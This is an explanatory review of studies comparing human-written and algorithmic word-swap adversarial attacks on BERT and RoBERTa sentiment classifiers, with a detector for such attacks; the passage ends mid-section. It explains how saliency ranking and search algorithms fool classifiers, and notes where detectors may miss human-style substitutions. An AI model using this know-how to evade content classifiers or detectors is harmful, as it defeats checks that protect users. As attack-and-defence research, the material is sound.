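# Human and machine adversarial examples for text classifiers: the studies by Maximilian Mozes and colleagues

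## Fooling text classifiers by swapping words, and the doubts raised by 2020

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to texts, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative for a film review. Someone who wants to get a text past a classifier can try swapping single words for others. If the classifier then chooses the wrong label, but a human reader would still give the text its original one, the altered text is a word-level adversarial example. Algorithms for generating these examples had very high success rates, but by 2020 doubts had built up because many of the texts counted as successes read badly or no longer meant the same thing. These doubts led to two studies. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared texts written by crowdworkers with the output of four attack algorithms.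 *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) then analysed which words the crowdworkers had changed.

### From images to text

A classifier assigns a probability to each label and predicts the label with the highest one. That probability is its confidence. In a typical example from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), a classifier labelled a review negative, with 78.0% confidence, when it complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and changed two less important words. The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, though a human reader would still see it as negative.

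The idea started with pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that adding a pattern too faint for people to see could make image classifiers mislabel a picture, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a change of about that size is invisible. But a linear classifier adds up the weighted values of all the pixels. If an attacker nudges each of n pixel values by ε in the direction its weight favours, and the average weight has size m, the total shifts by ε × m × n. With enough pixels, this is enough to change the label. The paper's demonstration, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses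 in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, changed a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

Text has no equivalent of the faint pattern, because a reader can see every swap and there is no word a thousandth of the way from "good" to "fine". A single swap can also change the right answer. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) give the example of changing "she" to "he" to fool a program that identifies gender. The prediction changes, but the attack is invalid because the correct label changes too. Researchers therefore needed a condition other than invisibility. At a minimum, people must still give the altered text its original label. Many researchers also wanted the text to keep its meaning, be grammatical or sound natural, but they checked these properties in different ways.

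### Queries, success rates and saliency

The four algorithms that Mozes and colleagues later compared with people are black-box attacks. The attacker cannot see the classifier's parameters or gradients (which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input) and can only submit texts and read the probabilities it returns. Each request for a prediction is called a query. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts that the classifier mislabels afterwards. If an attack on 200 reviews leaves 170 of them mislabelled, its success rate is 85%, even if half of those 170 no longer make sense.

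Some attacks also need to know which words matter most to the classifier. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, define the saliency of word i as a difference between two outputs:

saliency of word i = P(correct label | full text) − P(correct label | text with word i masked)

Suppose a classifier gives "the plot is dreadful" a 0.96 probability of being negative. Masking "dreadful" lowers the probability to 0.61, so that word has a saliency of 0.35. Masking "plot" lowers it only to 0.95, a saliency of 0.01, so an attacker would start with "dreadful". Calculating these saliencies takes one query per word plus one for the full text, or 216 queries for a review of 215 words, the average length in IMDb, a standard collection of film reviews.

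Trying every combination of swaps is impractical. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) put the number of altered texts at (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T possible substitutes each. Twenty words with two substitutes each allow about 3.5 billion versions. So an attack needs a rule for which swaps are allowed and a method of searching among them.

### The four algorithms

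Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler, which works through a text one word at a time.

1. It deletes each word in turn, ranks the words by the effect on the classifier's output, and drops function words such as "the".
2. For the top-ranked word it collects up to 50 near-synonyms. It finds them with word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words, which other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together.
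3. It discards candidates with a different part of speech. It also discards those that move the whole text too far from the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a passage into a single vector.
4. It queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any of them flips the label, it takes the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word.

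This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step available and never goes back. Jin and colleagues ran it on IMDb reviews against BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The attack reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, and it used an average of 1,134 queries per review.

Alzantot and colleagues' Genetic attack evolves a population of altered texts. To alter a text, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms, and finds that word's closest neighbours among word vectors. It uses a language model to keep the few that best fit the surrounding words, then inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. The attack starts with 60 texts altered this way. In each generation, it scores every text by the probability of the wrong label and stops if the best one fools the classifier.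 Otherwise, it keeps the best text unchanged and replaces the others with children. To make a child, it draws two parents, favouring high scorers, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and then changes one more word. It gives up after 20 generations. On IMDb, it fooled an LSTM, an older and weaker type of network than BERT, 97% of the time.

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, objected that word vectors ignore context. In "The restaurant service was poor", a list of synonyms may offer "broke" for "poor". BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them, much as TextFooler does, but then masks the chosen word and has BERT propose replacements that fit the sentence. These can still change the meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad", so BAE filters the candidates by part of speech and sentence similarity before making its greedy choice. Annotators found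 the results more natural than TextFooler's, though less natural than the original texts. Some versions of BAE also insert words, but Mozes and colleagues used the version that only replaces them.

SememePSO, by Zang and colleagues, takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. One word may replace another if they share a part of speech and some sense of each has the same sememes. The search method is particle swarm optimization, which was inspired by flocking birds. Each of 60 "particles" is one altered text, again scored by the probability of the wrong label. The algorithm records each particle's best version so far and the best version found by the whole swarm. In each round, it copies words from these versions into the current texts, at first mostly from a particle's own best and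 later mostly from the swarm's. Random extra swaps keep the search from settling too early. They become rarer as a text differs more from the original, and stop once half its words have changed.

### What readers made of the results

The researchers who devised these attacks had checked them with people, and the results looked good. Alzantot and colleagues had 20 volunteers label altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Jin and colleagues reported 92% agreement on short film reviews, with a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1.

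Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, thought that such checks were too easy to pass. People tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, whatever has happened to the meaning. The field also had no common definition of success, so they proposed sorting the conditions on an altered text into four kinds, which they illustrated with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

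- Semantics: the meaning stays the same. "A winter's day" breaks this.
- Grammaticality: the change adds no errors. "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the two texts stay close character by character, which a spelling like "5umm3r's" undermines.
- Non-suspicion: the text appears unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense, but a reader would suspect that someone had tampered with it.

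The attacker's goal determines which of these matter. A plagiarist needs good grammar, while people who download a pirated document may not care that someone has altered it.

Morris and colleagues then tested TextFooler and Genetic. They showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They proposed a minimum average of 4, "Agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and Genetic's 2.70. One of TextFooler's texts turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of Genetic's had more errors than the originals. Judges who were shown a mix of real short reviews and ones altered by TextFooler correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected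 by chance.

These ratings are fairly noisy, since on average only about five of the ten judges chose the same point on the scale. The threshold of 4 is also a proposal, and it applies to meaning, which is a stricter test than sentiment. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative, so the 92.3% from Alzantot and colleagues and the 2.70 from Morris and colleagues can both be correct.

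### Stricter rules, and what a success rate measures

Morris and colleagues next looked for automatic filters that would agree with human readers. After asking crowdworkers about pairs of words and pairs of passages, they set minimum similarities of 0.9 between the vectors of a word and its substitute, and 0.98 between the vectors of the original and altered texts. They reported that TextFooler had required only 0.5 for words, although Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search, added the new thresholds and the grammar checker, and called the result TFAdjusted.

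On IMDb, the average meaning rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06, and the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. On Yelp reviews, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. The word threshold caused most of the drop. When Morris and colleagues removed it, the success rate on IMDb rose to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar checker.

Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for Genetic, but the two attacks differed in which swaps they allowed as well as in how they searched, so the result doesn't show which search was better. Looser rules leave more texts to try, including more bad ones. Morris and colleagues compared the two searches under the same rules on short film reviews. Under TextFooler's rules, its greedy search had a success rate of 91.1% and Genetic's search had 95.0%. Under the strict rules, the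 rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. Genetic's search was slightly better both times but used more than 40 times as many queries.

Yoo and colleagues, an overlapping team at the University of Virginia, ran a larger comparison. They attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with several search methods, and took substitute words from word vectors, from the lexical database WordNet or from HowNet, each with its own similarity filters. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries per review in brackets.

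| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Changing the allowed swaps shifts the success rate by 49 to 58 points, compared with at most 21 for changing the search method. For this reason, the maintainers of TextAttack, the software library both teams used for their experiments, advise against comparing published attacks directly.

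The 13.9% is the yield of one greedy search constrained by automatic filters, so it does not show that valid word-level examples are rare. A filter that compares two words without their context will reject some swaps that any reader would accept, whereas a person can judge the context. The algorithms mostly failed once they had to respect meaning and grammar, which left open whether even a fluent human writer could routinely make valid word-level adversarial examples. Maximilian Mozes, Max Bartolo, Pontus Stenetorp, Bennett Kleinberg and Lewis Griffin, all at University College London, tested this with crowdworkers. Mozes was a doctoral student, and his profile on the conference-talk site Underline lists Griffin and Kleinberg, who was also at Tilburg University, as his supervisors.

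## The 2021 experiment: people and algorithms attack the same film reviews

In November 2021, Mozes and colleagues presented their comparison at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. People and algorithms altered the same film reviews to attack the same classifier, and both could only replace single words. Other people, who had not taken part in the attacks, then read the results. The classifier was RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, which Mozes and colleagues trained to label IMDb reviews positive or negative. It labelled 93.8% of unseen reviews correctly. With 125 million parameters, it is tiny by current standards, so the success rates below apply to this model, not to today's systems.

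### How the crowdworkers made their texts

Mozes and colleagues recruited 43 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They accepted only workers in Canada, the US or the UK with more than 1,000 completed jobs and an approval rate above 98%. Almost none of them would have heard of adversarial examples, so the first three of the four tasks were training. Each worker produced four texts per task.

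1. Write a film review with a given sentiment. The classifier predicted the intended sentiment for 90% of these.
2. Write a review from scratch that the classifier gets wrong. Workers managed this 80% of the time.
3. Take an existing IMDb review and fool the classifier by swapping single words, with no concern for meaning or grammar. The success rate was 86%.
4. Do the same, but preserve the meaning and keep the text grammatical. The success rate fell to 48.8%.

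The fourth task was the main experiment. It produced 170 altered reviews, after Mozes and colleagues dropped two because of technical errors. The fall in the success rate from 86% to 48.8% is a fair measure of the conditions' effect, since the workers, the interface and the classifier stayed the same. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the fall, because Mozes and colleagues also gave the task to academic researchers who worked on language processing, and their success rate was even lower.

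The interface coloured each word by its saliency and showed the classifier's new prediction after every change a worker submitted. Workers could undo changes and switch the colours off. They had to submit at least 15 changes per review before moving on, and they saw their four reviews from shortest to longest. The live feedback showed them when a word swap lowered the classifier's confidence, but they had to judge for themselves whether a reader would still see the same review.

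### The algorithms and the raters

Mozes and colleagues then ran Genetic, BAE, TextFooler and SememePSO on the same 170 reviews. They used the TextAttack library with its default settings, so TextFooler ran with the loose similarity rules that Morris and colleagues had criticised the year before. For Genetic, they used a faster variant of the original algorithm. To check that their classifier was not unusual, Mozes and colleagues compared the attacks' success rates against it with those against a second RoBERTa model. The largest difference was 4.7 percentage points, for Genetic.

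For the reading stage, they hired people on Prolific, another recruitment site. One group of 120 rated sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and a separate group of 120 rated naturalness from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). Each text received 3.55 ratings on average. If a worker had fooled the classifier, raters saw that worker's first successful version. Otherwise, they saw the version that most lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

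Mozes and colleagues counted an average sentiment rating below 3 as negative and one above 3 as positive, and left out 80 texts that averaged exactly 3. On the unaltered reviews, the ratings correlated with the IMDb labels at 0.89, so a few raters per text were enough to identify the sentiment of an ordinary review.

### How many attacks were valid

The table's naturalness and query figures cover only attacks that fooled the classifier and preserved the sentiment. The grammar figures cover all 170 texts per attacker, including failed attacks. The "valid success" column is calculated from the two columns before it and does not appear in the study.

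| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment preserved among successes | Valid success (approximate) | Loss of naturalness, in points | Texts with more grammar errors than the original | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 92.4% | 292.8 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 56.5% | 515.2 |
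| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% | 140,956 |

People had a higher success rate than Genetic and BAE, but their successful attacks were the least likely to preserve the sentiment. The share of reviews where an attack both succeeded and preserved the sentiment was 0.488 × 0.58 ≈ 0.28 for people, or about 48 of the 170 reviews, and 0.994 × 0.93 ≈ 0.92 for TextFooler. With 170 reviews, the gaps between people, Genetic and BAE are too small to mean much, but TextFooler and SememePSO are far ahead.

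These figures are approximate because of the 80 excluded texts. Counting a review that averages exactly 3 as a failure to preserve sentiment would lower all the estimates, probably most of all the one for people. People's successful texts moved the sentiment rating by 1.15 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the algorithms, so more of them probably ended up in the middle of the scale.

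Readers judged that 58% of the workers' successful attempts kept the original sentiment and that the other 42% reversed it. Because there are only two labels, the classifier's new label was correct for that 42%. Among the workers' failed attempts, 90% kept their original sentiment. Many workers seem to have given up some of the meaning when neutral word swaps didn't change the classifier's label.

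After the doubts raised in 2020, it was unclear whether a fluent writer could routinely make valid word-level examples. This experiment suggests that people can make them, but not routinely, since roughly seven in ten attempts failed even with live feedback. Whether TextFooler's 92% success rate shows that the task is easy depends on how strictly "valid" is defined.

### "One of the dullest movies"

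One review in the data set recommends a film to anyone who has trouble sleeping. The reviewer calls the electric planes "the only neat thing" about it, wonders how big stars could be in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", and ends by leaving to finish a nap. Apostrophes and capitals had been removed from the data set. Raters gave the original review an average of 1.9 for sentiment and 4.5 for naturalness.

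TextFooler changed one word, "dullest", to "neatest", and the classifier switched to positive. The phrase now has the opposite meaning, but raters still gave the whole review a 1.0 for sentiment, the lowest possible score. The low score makes sense because the review still opens by offering the film as a cure for insomnia and ends with a nap, which makes "neatest" read as sarcasm. The study's rule counts this as a valid success, though a rule that required attacks to preserve the meaning would reject it.

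SememePSO also changed only "dullest", replacing it with "deepest". BAE changed it to "liest", which is not a word and is probably one of the many word fragments in BERT's vocabulary. Both texts fooled the classifier and scored 1.0 for sentiment. BAE's scored 3.7 for naturalness, which seems high for a text containing a non-word.

The crowdworker made seven swaps. "Trouble sleeping" became "difficulty resting", "nap" became "break", "neat" became "clever", "sweet" became "delightful", "boggles" became "amazes" and "dullest" became "simplest". The swaps changed the classifier's label, and raters gave the text 1.4 for sentiment and 4.3 for naturalness. Most of the swaps are close in meaning, and none is as blunt as "neatest". But "simplest" doesn't mean "dullest", and "it amazes the mind" is not quite idiomatic.

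Genetic made 14 swaps, including "dad in this movie" for "pop in this movie" and "electricity airplanes" for "electric planes", but failed to change the classifier's negative prediction. Raters gave the altered review 1.5 for naturalness.

Preserving the label is therefore a much weaker condition than preserving the meaning, at least in long reviews, where a reader has plenty of other evidence of the writer's opinion. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to the crowdworkers, who were told to preserve meaning and grammar but, like the algorithms, were judged mainly on whether their changes preserved the label.

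### Were the texts equally natural?

Mozes and colleagues concluded that texts by people and by algorithms were similar in naturalness. Their measure was the drop from a review's original rating to its rating after the attack, and they compared the average drops using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. TextFooler's successful texts lost 0.67 points and people's lost 0.50, with a pooled standard deviation of about 1.3:

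d = (0.67 − 0.50) / 1.3 ≈ 0.13

The values below compare the algorithms with people on successful attacks. A negative value means that the algorithm's texts lost less naturalness than people's did.

- Genetic: −0.55, with a confidence interval from −1.22 to 0.12
- SememePSO: −0.26, from −0.81 to 0.30
- BAE: −0.23, from −0.88 to 0.42
- TextFooler: 0.13, from −0.41 to 0.67

All four intervals contain zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant, but this does not show that the texts are equally natural. To show that, an interval would have to fit inside a range of differences too small to matter, such as −0.2 to 0.2, and all four extend well beyond it. The interval for Genetic includes a very large advantage over people. The intervals are wide partly because Mozes and colleagues set them at 99.75% instead of the usual 95%, to allow for 20 comparisons. This sensibly guards against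 false positives but makes real differences harder to detect. By a rough calculation, a 95% interval for Genetic would run from about −1.0 to −0.1 and exclude zero.

The comparison also has a selection problem. It covers only texts that passed the sentiment check, which removed 42% of people's successes and 7% of TextFooler's, and the remaining texts come from different reviews. TextFooler's come from nearly the whole set, including the hard reviews, whereas those from people, Genetic and BAE come from the minority of reviews where the attack worked. Hard reviews presumably need more swaps, and more swaps went with lower naturalness ratings (a correlation of −0.31). TextFooler's larger loss of naturalness may therefore be due as much to which reviews its texts came from as to its choice of words.

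The ratings are noisy. Genetic's successful texts were rated 0.16 points more natural than the originals, but the algorithm is unlikely to have improved the writing, given that it produced the phrase "electricity airplanes". Mozes and colleagues noted that even the unaltered reviews received widely scattered ratings, which they attributed to the informal style of IMDb.

One difference involving people was significant. When crowdworkers failed to fool the classifier, their texts were still readable and lost only 0.14 points, while the texts from BAE's failed attacks lost 1.30 (d = −0.98). TextFooler failed only once, and that text, with 40.3% of its words replaced, lost 2.67 points.

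The grammar results are clearer. LanguageTool, an automatic checker, found an average of 10.8 errors in the original reviews, ignoring capitalisation. It found 11.2 in people's versions, between 11.0 and 11.7 in those from Genetic, TextFooler and SememePSO, and 15.0 in BAE's. People added errors to about a third of their texts, about the same share as Genetic. TextFooler and BAE added errors to more of their texts, and SememePSO to fewer.

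### What the 10.9 queries leave out

People needed an average of 10.9 queries to produce a successful adversarial text that preserved the sentiment. BAE needed 27 times as many, and SememePSO about 13,000 times as many. When Mozes and colleagues returned to the data in 2022, they called this the most striking finding and gave it as the reason for studying how people chose their words.

The 10.9 leaves out the queries behind the coloured highlighting, as Mozes and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. The review about the dullest movie has 87 words:

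- queries for the first saliency display: 87 for the words + 1 for the full text = 88
- average queries for the swaps themselves: 10.9
- total: about 99

If the interface recalculated the colours after every change, each swap required another 87 queries, and the total comes to nearly 1,000 queries, about double TextFooler's average. For a review of 215 words, the IMDb average, calculating the saliency colours once brings people's total to about 227 queries, not far below BAE's 292.8.

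This matters because the counts for BAE and TextFooler do include the queries used to rank the words, which can be a large share of the total. When Yoo and colleagues attacked Yelp reviews and ranked the words by masking each one, the attack averaged 187 queries per success. When they ranked the words by the classifier's gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot see, the average fell to 55 and the success rate stayed at 33.2%.

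A fairer comparison would count the ranking queries for both sides or for neither. If they are counted, BAE needs about 1.3 times as many queries as people on an average review. If they are not, BAE needs roughly 78 queries for its swaps, about 7 times as many as people. These figures are rough because they assume that the attacked reviews were of average length. It is also uncertain how much the workers relied on the colours, which they could switch off. Mozes and colleagues later wrote that they could not be sure anyone had used them. For a worker who ignored the colours, 10.9 queries is the right figure.

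Even then, people and algorithms did not make the same number of queries. People who failed stopped after an average of 17.5 queries, while Genetic made 8,069 before it stopped. People might have succeeded more often if they had kept trying, and the algorithms would have succeeded less often with fewer queries. Mozes and colleagues warned that a direct comparison of success rates could therefore mislead, and suggested testing the algorithms with as few queries as people made. A cap of 17 queries would stop BAE and TextFooler before they had finished ranking the words of almost any review.

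Other attacks don't need a ranking. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) picked words and substitutes at random and kept any swap that lowered the classifier's confidence. On film reviews about a sentence long, this fooled BERT 17.3% of the time under strict similarity rules, with an average of 15 queries. A greedy search with a ranking needed 30 queries to reach 17.0%. Without the rules, random swapping succeeded 98.7% of the time with 16 queries, but it changed more than a third of the words. So on short texts, a program that doesn't understand language can succeed with as few queries as a person could make.

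Long reviews are harder to attack. In *BufferSearch* (2023), Lv, Wang and colleagues reported that the same random method needed 125 queries on IMDb and only reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 62.8%. Their own attack, which remembers which swaps worked on earlier texts and skips the unpromising ones, reduced accuracy to 11.7% with 502 queries, compared with 694 for TextFooler. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) describes another attack that reduced query counts by a factor of 3 to 30 with no loss of effectiveness. The totals for the four algorithms of 2018 to 2020 are therefore partly due to how little effort had gone into reducing queries. People may still need fewer queries on long reviews, but none of these experiments used the RoBERTa classifier and the 170 reviews, so the comparison that Mozes and colleagues proposed is still missing.

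People used fewer queries than the algorithms but took longer. Mozes and colleagues had expected the job to take under an hour, but participants needed an average of 111 minutes for the fourth task, or about 28 minutes per review. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, so some participants must have taken much longer or left the page open while they did something else. The average also includes time spent on changes made after a success, because of the minimum of 15. Even so, a computer can run several hundred queries on a model this small in about a minute, so an attacker with a private copy of the classifier would have little reason to prefer the slower method. Using few queries is more useful against an online service that monitors for attacks, because, as Lv and colleagues point out, large numbers of queries are easy to detect.

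## The 2022 analysis: which words people changed

In 2022, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin reanalysed the experiment's data to find out how people had managed with an average of 10.9 queries. They kept only the altered reviews that raters thought still had their original sentiment, whether or not the classifier misclassified them. They compared each replaced word with its substitute, which gave them 1,303 word pairs from people and between 946 and 2,437 from each algorithm. Judging by the averages for successes and failures, about two thirds of people's pairs come from attacks that failed. Most of TextFooler's pairs and all of SememePSO's come from attacks that succeeded.

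### A detector for rare words

The team already had a reason to look at word frequency. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, had found that attack algorithms tend to replace common words with rarer ones. On IMDb, a typical word that Genetic replaced occurred about 670 times in the classifier's training data, and a typical substitute about 40 times. They built a detector that tries to undo such swaps:

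1. Look up φ(x), the natural logarithm of the number of times word x occurs in the training data. Any word with φ(x) below a threshold δ counts as rare.
2. For each rare word, collect its synonyms from WordNet and its nearest neighbours among word vectors. Put the most frequent of these in its place, provided that it is more common than the word itself.
3. Give the classifier both the text as received, X, and the new version, X′. If y is the label that the classifier predicted for X, flag the text as adversarial when

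P(y | X) − P(y | X′) > γ

The reasoning is that replacing a few rare words with common synonyms should not change the label of an unaltered review, whereas the label of an adversarial review depends on its unusual words. In one example, the attack by Ren and colleagues changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. After the detector changed the two words back to "smart" and "sweet", the classifier labelled the text positive with 99.9% confidence, so its confidence in "negative" had dropped by about 56 points.

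Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the detector would flag at most 10% of unaltered texts in a validation set. On IMDb reviews and a RoBERTa classifier, the detector caught between 76.4% and 92.0% of successful attacks, depending on the algorithm, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of ordinary reviews. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, the best case gives a precision (the share of flagged texts that are adversarial) of 92.0 / (92.0 + 9.3) ≈ 90.8%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks caught, is 91.4%. This slightly overstates the detector's performance, because it comes from a simple synonym attack that the team had also used to choose δ. DISP, a more complicated detector that uses two BERT models, scored 89.0% on the same attack. The new detector's largest lead over DISP was 13 points, on an attack that replaces random words with random synonyms. On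 single-sentence reviews, the new detector caught only 57.0% to 74.7% of attacks.

### People chose more common words

The table gives the 2022 measurements for successful and failed attacks combined. The frequency gap is the average of φ(replaced word) − φ(substitute). Because φ is a logarithm, a gap of 0.6 for people means that a typical substitute is e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times rarer than the word it replaced. For TextFooler, the gap is 2.5, so a typical substitute is e^2.5 ≈ 12 times rarer.

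| Attacker | Frequency gap | Substitute rarer by a factor of | Distance between word vectors | Replaced words with sentiment | Substitutes with sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.47 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.69 | 16.5% | 4.3% |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 11 | 0.66 | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 12 | 0.57 | 19.8% | 14.2% |

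People's gap differed significantly from every algorithm's. Its effect size was small (d = 0.2), compared with 0.5 for Genetic and BAE and 0.8 for SememePSO and TextFooler. The algorithms' most extreme swaps included "cast" to "foundry" (Genetic), "movie" to "cancan" (SememePSO) and "good" to "buen" (TextFooler), which few English speakers would think of.

The frequency differences between the original words and people's substitutes also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.1 around the average of 0.6. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 42% of people's substitutes were more common than the words they replaced, compared with about 17% of TextFooler's. Some of the spread comes from how people typed, since two of their largest differences came from changing "i" to "i'am" and removing the comma after "this".

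### Would the detector catch people?

A detector that looks for rare words should have more trouble with attackers who don't rely on them. In 2020, Mozes and colleagues left open whether their detector would work when the frequency gap was small. Later researchers have tested it on attacks generated by algorithms, but no one seems to have published a test on human-written attacks, although the 170 reviews are public.

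*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), by Yoo, Jang and colleagues, contains the closest test. The team, based in South Korea, has no connection to the Yoo who compared search methods. They also attacked a RoBERTa classifier of IMDb reviews, and set the detector to flag 10% of unaltered texts. It caught 92.1% of attacks by Ren and colleagues' algorithm and 85.1% of TextFooler's, but only 69.2% of those by TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, and 61.5% of BAE's. Yoo and colleagues attributed the drop to the detector's reliance on rare words. That supports the prediction about people, because TFAdjusted has to stay closer to the original meaning than TextFooler does, and the crowdworkers were also told to preserve the meaning.

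Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, also found that the detector was weak against BAE, with an F1 score of 65.6% on IMDb, compared with 83.8% against an improved version of Genetic. But BAE has a larger frequency gap than Genetic in the 2022 measurements, so the size of the gap can't be the only thing that affects detection.

The detector's first two steps suggest why. To catch an attack, it needs a substitute rare enough to fall below δ and a common synonym that restores the original meaning. BAE picks words that fit the sentence but often aren't synonyms of the original. If an attack turns "bad" into "good", no synonym of "good" will undo it. People's substitutes are less often rare, which should help them evade the detector, but many are near-synonyms, which should make the rare ones easy to reverse. I would guess that the detection rate for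 human attacks is below TextFooler's, but the existing results don't show how far below.

Newer detectors leave the same gap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, mask words, let a language model fill them in and check whether the classifier changes its prediction. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a model trained to spot replaced words, mask the most suspicious ones and measure the change in confidence. Each team tested its method on four automated attacks. Substitutes that a person chose to suit the sentence might also be hard for these detectors to catch, since both depend on substitutes looking out of place.

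### Closeness in meaning

Mozes and colleagues compared the meanings of each replaced word and its substitute by measuring the cosine distance between their word vectors, which had been adjusted to keep synonyms close and antonyms apart. The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. People's substitutions averaged 0.47, closer than those of every algorithm except Genetic, which averaged 0.44. Genetic has an advantage because it picks its substitutes from vectors of this kind, but TextFooler does too and averaged 0.57.

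The averages leave out 24% of people's pairs and 42% of BAE's because vectors were missing. The distance between two words also doesn't always show whether a swap keeps the meaning. SememePSO's closest pairs include "positive" to "negative", and TextFooler's include "two" to "three". One of people's most distant pairs is "guard" to "kilter", probably from changing "off guard" to "off kilter", a reasonable swap that only makes sense in context.

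People's replacement words were also further from the originals in successful attacks (0.52) than in failed ones (0.44). The same was true of the vectors for whole reviews, which moved 0.043 from the original in people's successful attacks and 0.031 in their failed ones. For Genetic and BAE, failed texts ended up more than twice as far from the original as successful ones, probably because these algorithms keep replacing words when an attack isn't working. People replaced slightly fewer words in their successes than in their failures (7.5% against 8.6%), so their successes seem to come from choosing more distant replacements rather than replacing more words.

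Some of these swaps reversed the meaning of a word. Crowdworkers changed "best" to "worst", "love" to "hate", "enjoyed" to "hated" and "idiotic" to "excellent", despite instructions to preserve the meaning. These swaps all come from reviews that passed the sentiment check, so the rest of each review must have outweighed them. Algorithms also made such swaps. SememePSO changed "amazing" to "terrible", and TextFooler changed "worst" to "greatest".

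### Sentiment words and position

About 23% of the words that people replaced appear in a standard list of positive and negative words. Mozes and colleagues concluded that people target such words more than algorithms do, but the evidence is thin. People's share differed significantly only from BAE's, and SememePSO's was about the same as theirs. The analysis also doesn't include the share of sentiment words in the full reviews, so it is unclear whether people sought them out. The difference is clearer among the substitutes. People usually replaced one sentiment word with another, or at least added about as many as they removed, while only 4.3% of BAE's substitutes were sentiment words.

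People, TextFooler and SememePSO all made more changes near the beginning and end of a review, whereas Genetic and BAE spread theirs evenly. Mozes and colleagues suggested that readers pay more attention to those parts. But readers' attention can't explain why TextFooler, an algorithm, showed the same pattern, so another possibility is that reviewers tend to put their verdicts there. The preference doesn't seem to have helped people, because their changes lowered the classifier's confidence by similar amounts wherever they made them.

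Timing mattered more, as the first few changes affected the classifier most and the effect dropped sharply after about the sixth. People may have tried their best ideas first. The minimum of 15 changes could also explain this pattern, because anyone who succeeded early had to keep making changes, and confidence in the correct label can't fall much further once it is near zero.

### Did people use the saliency colours?

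Mozes and colleagues calculated three correlations to find out whether people relied on word saliency:

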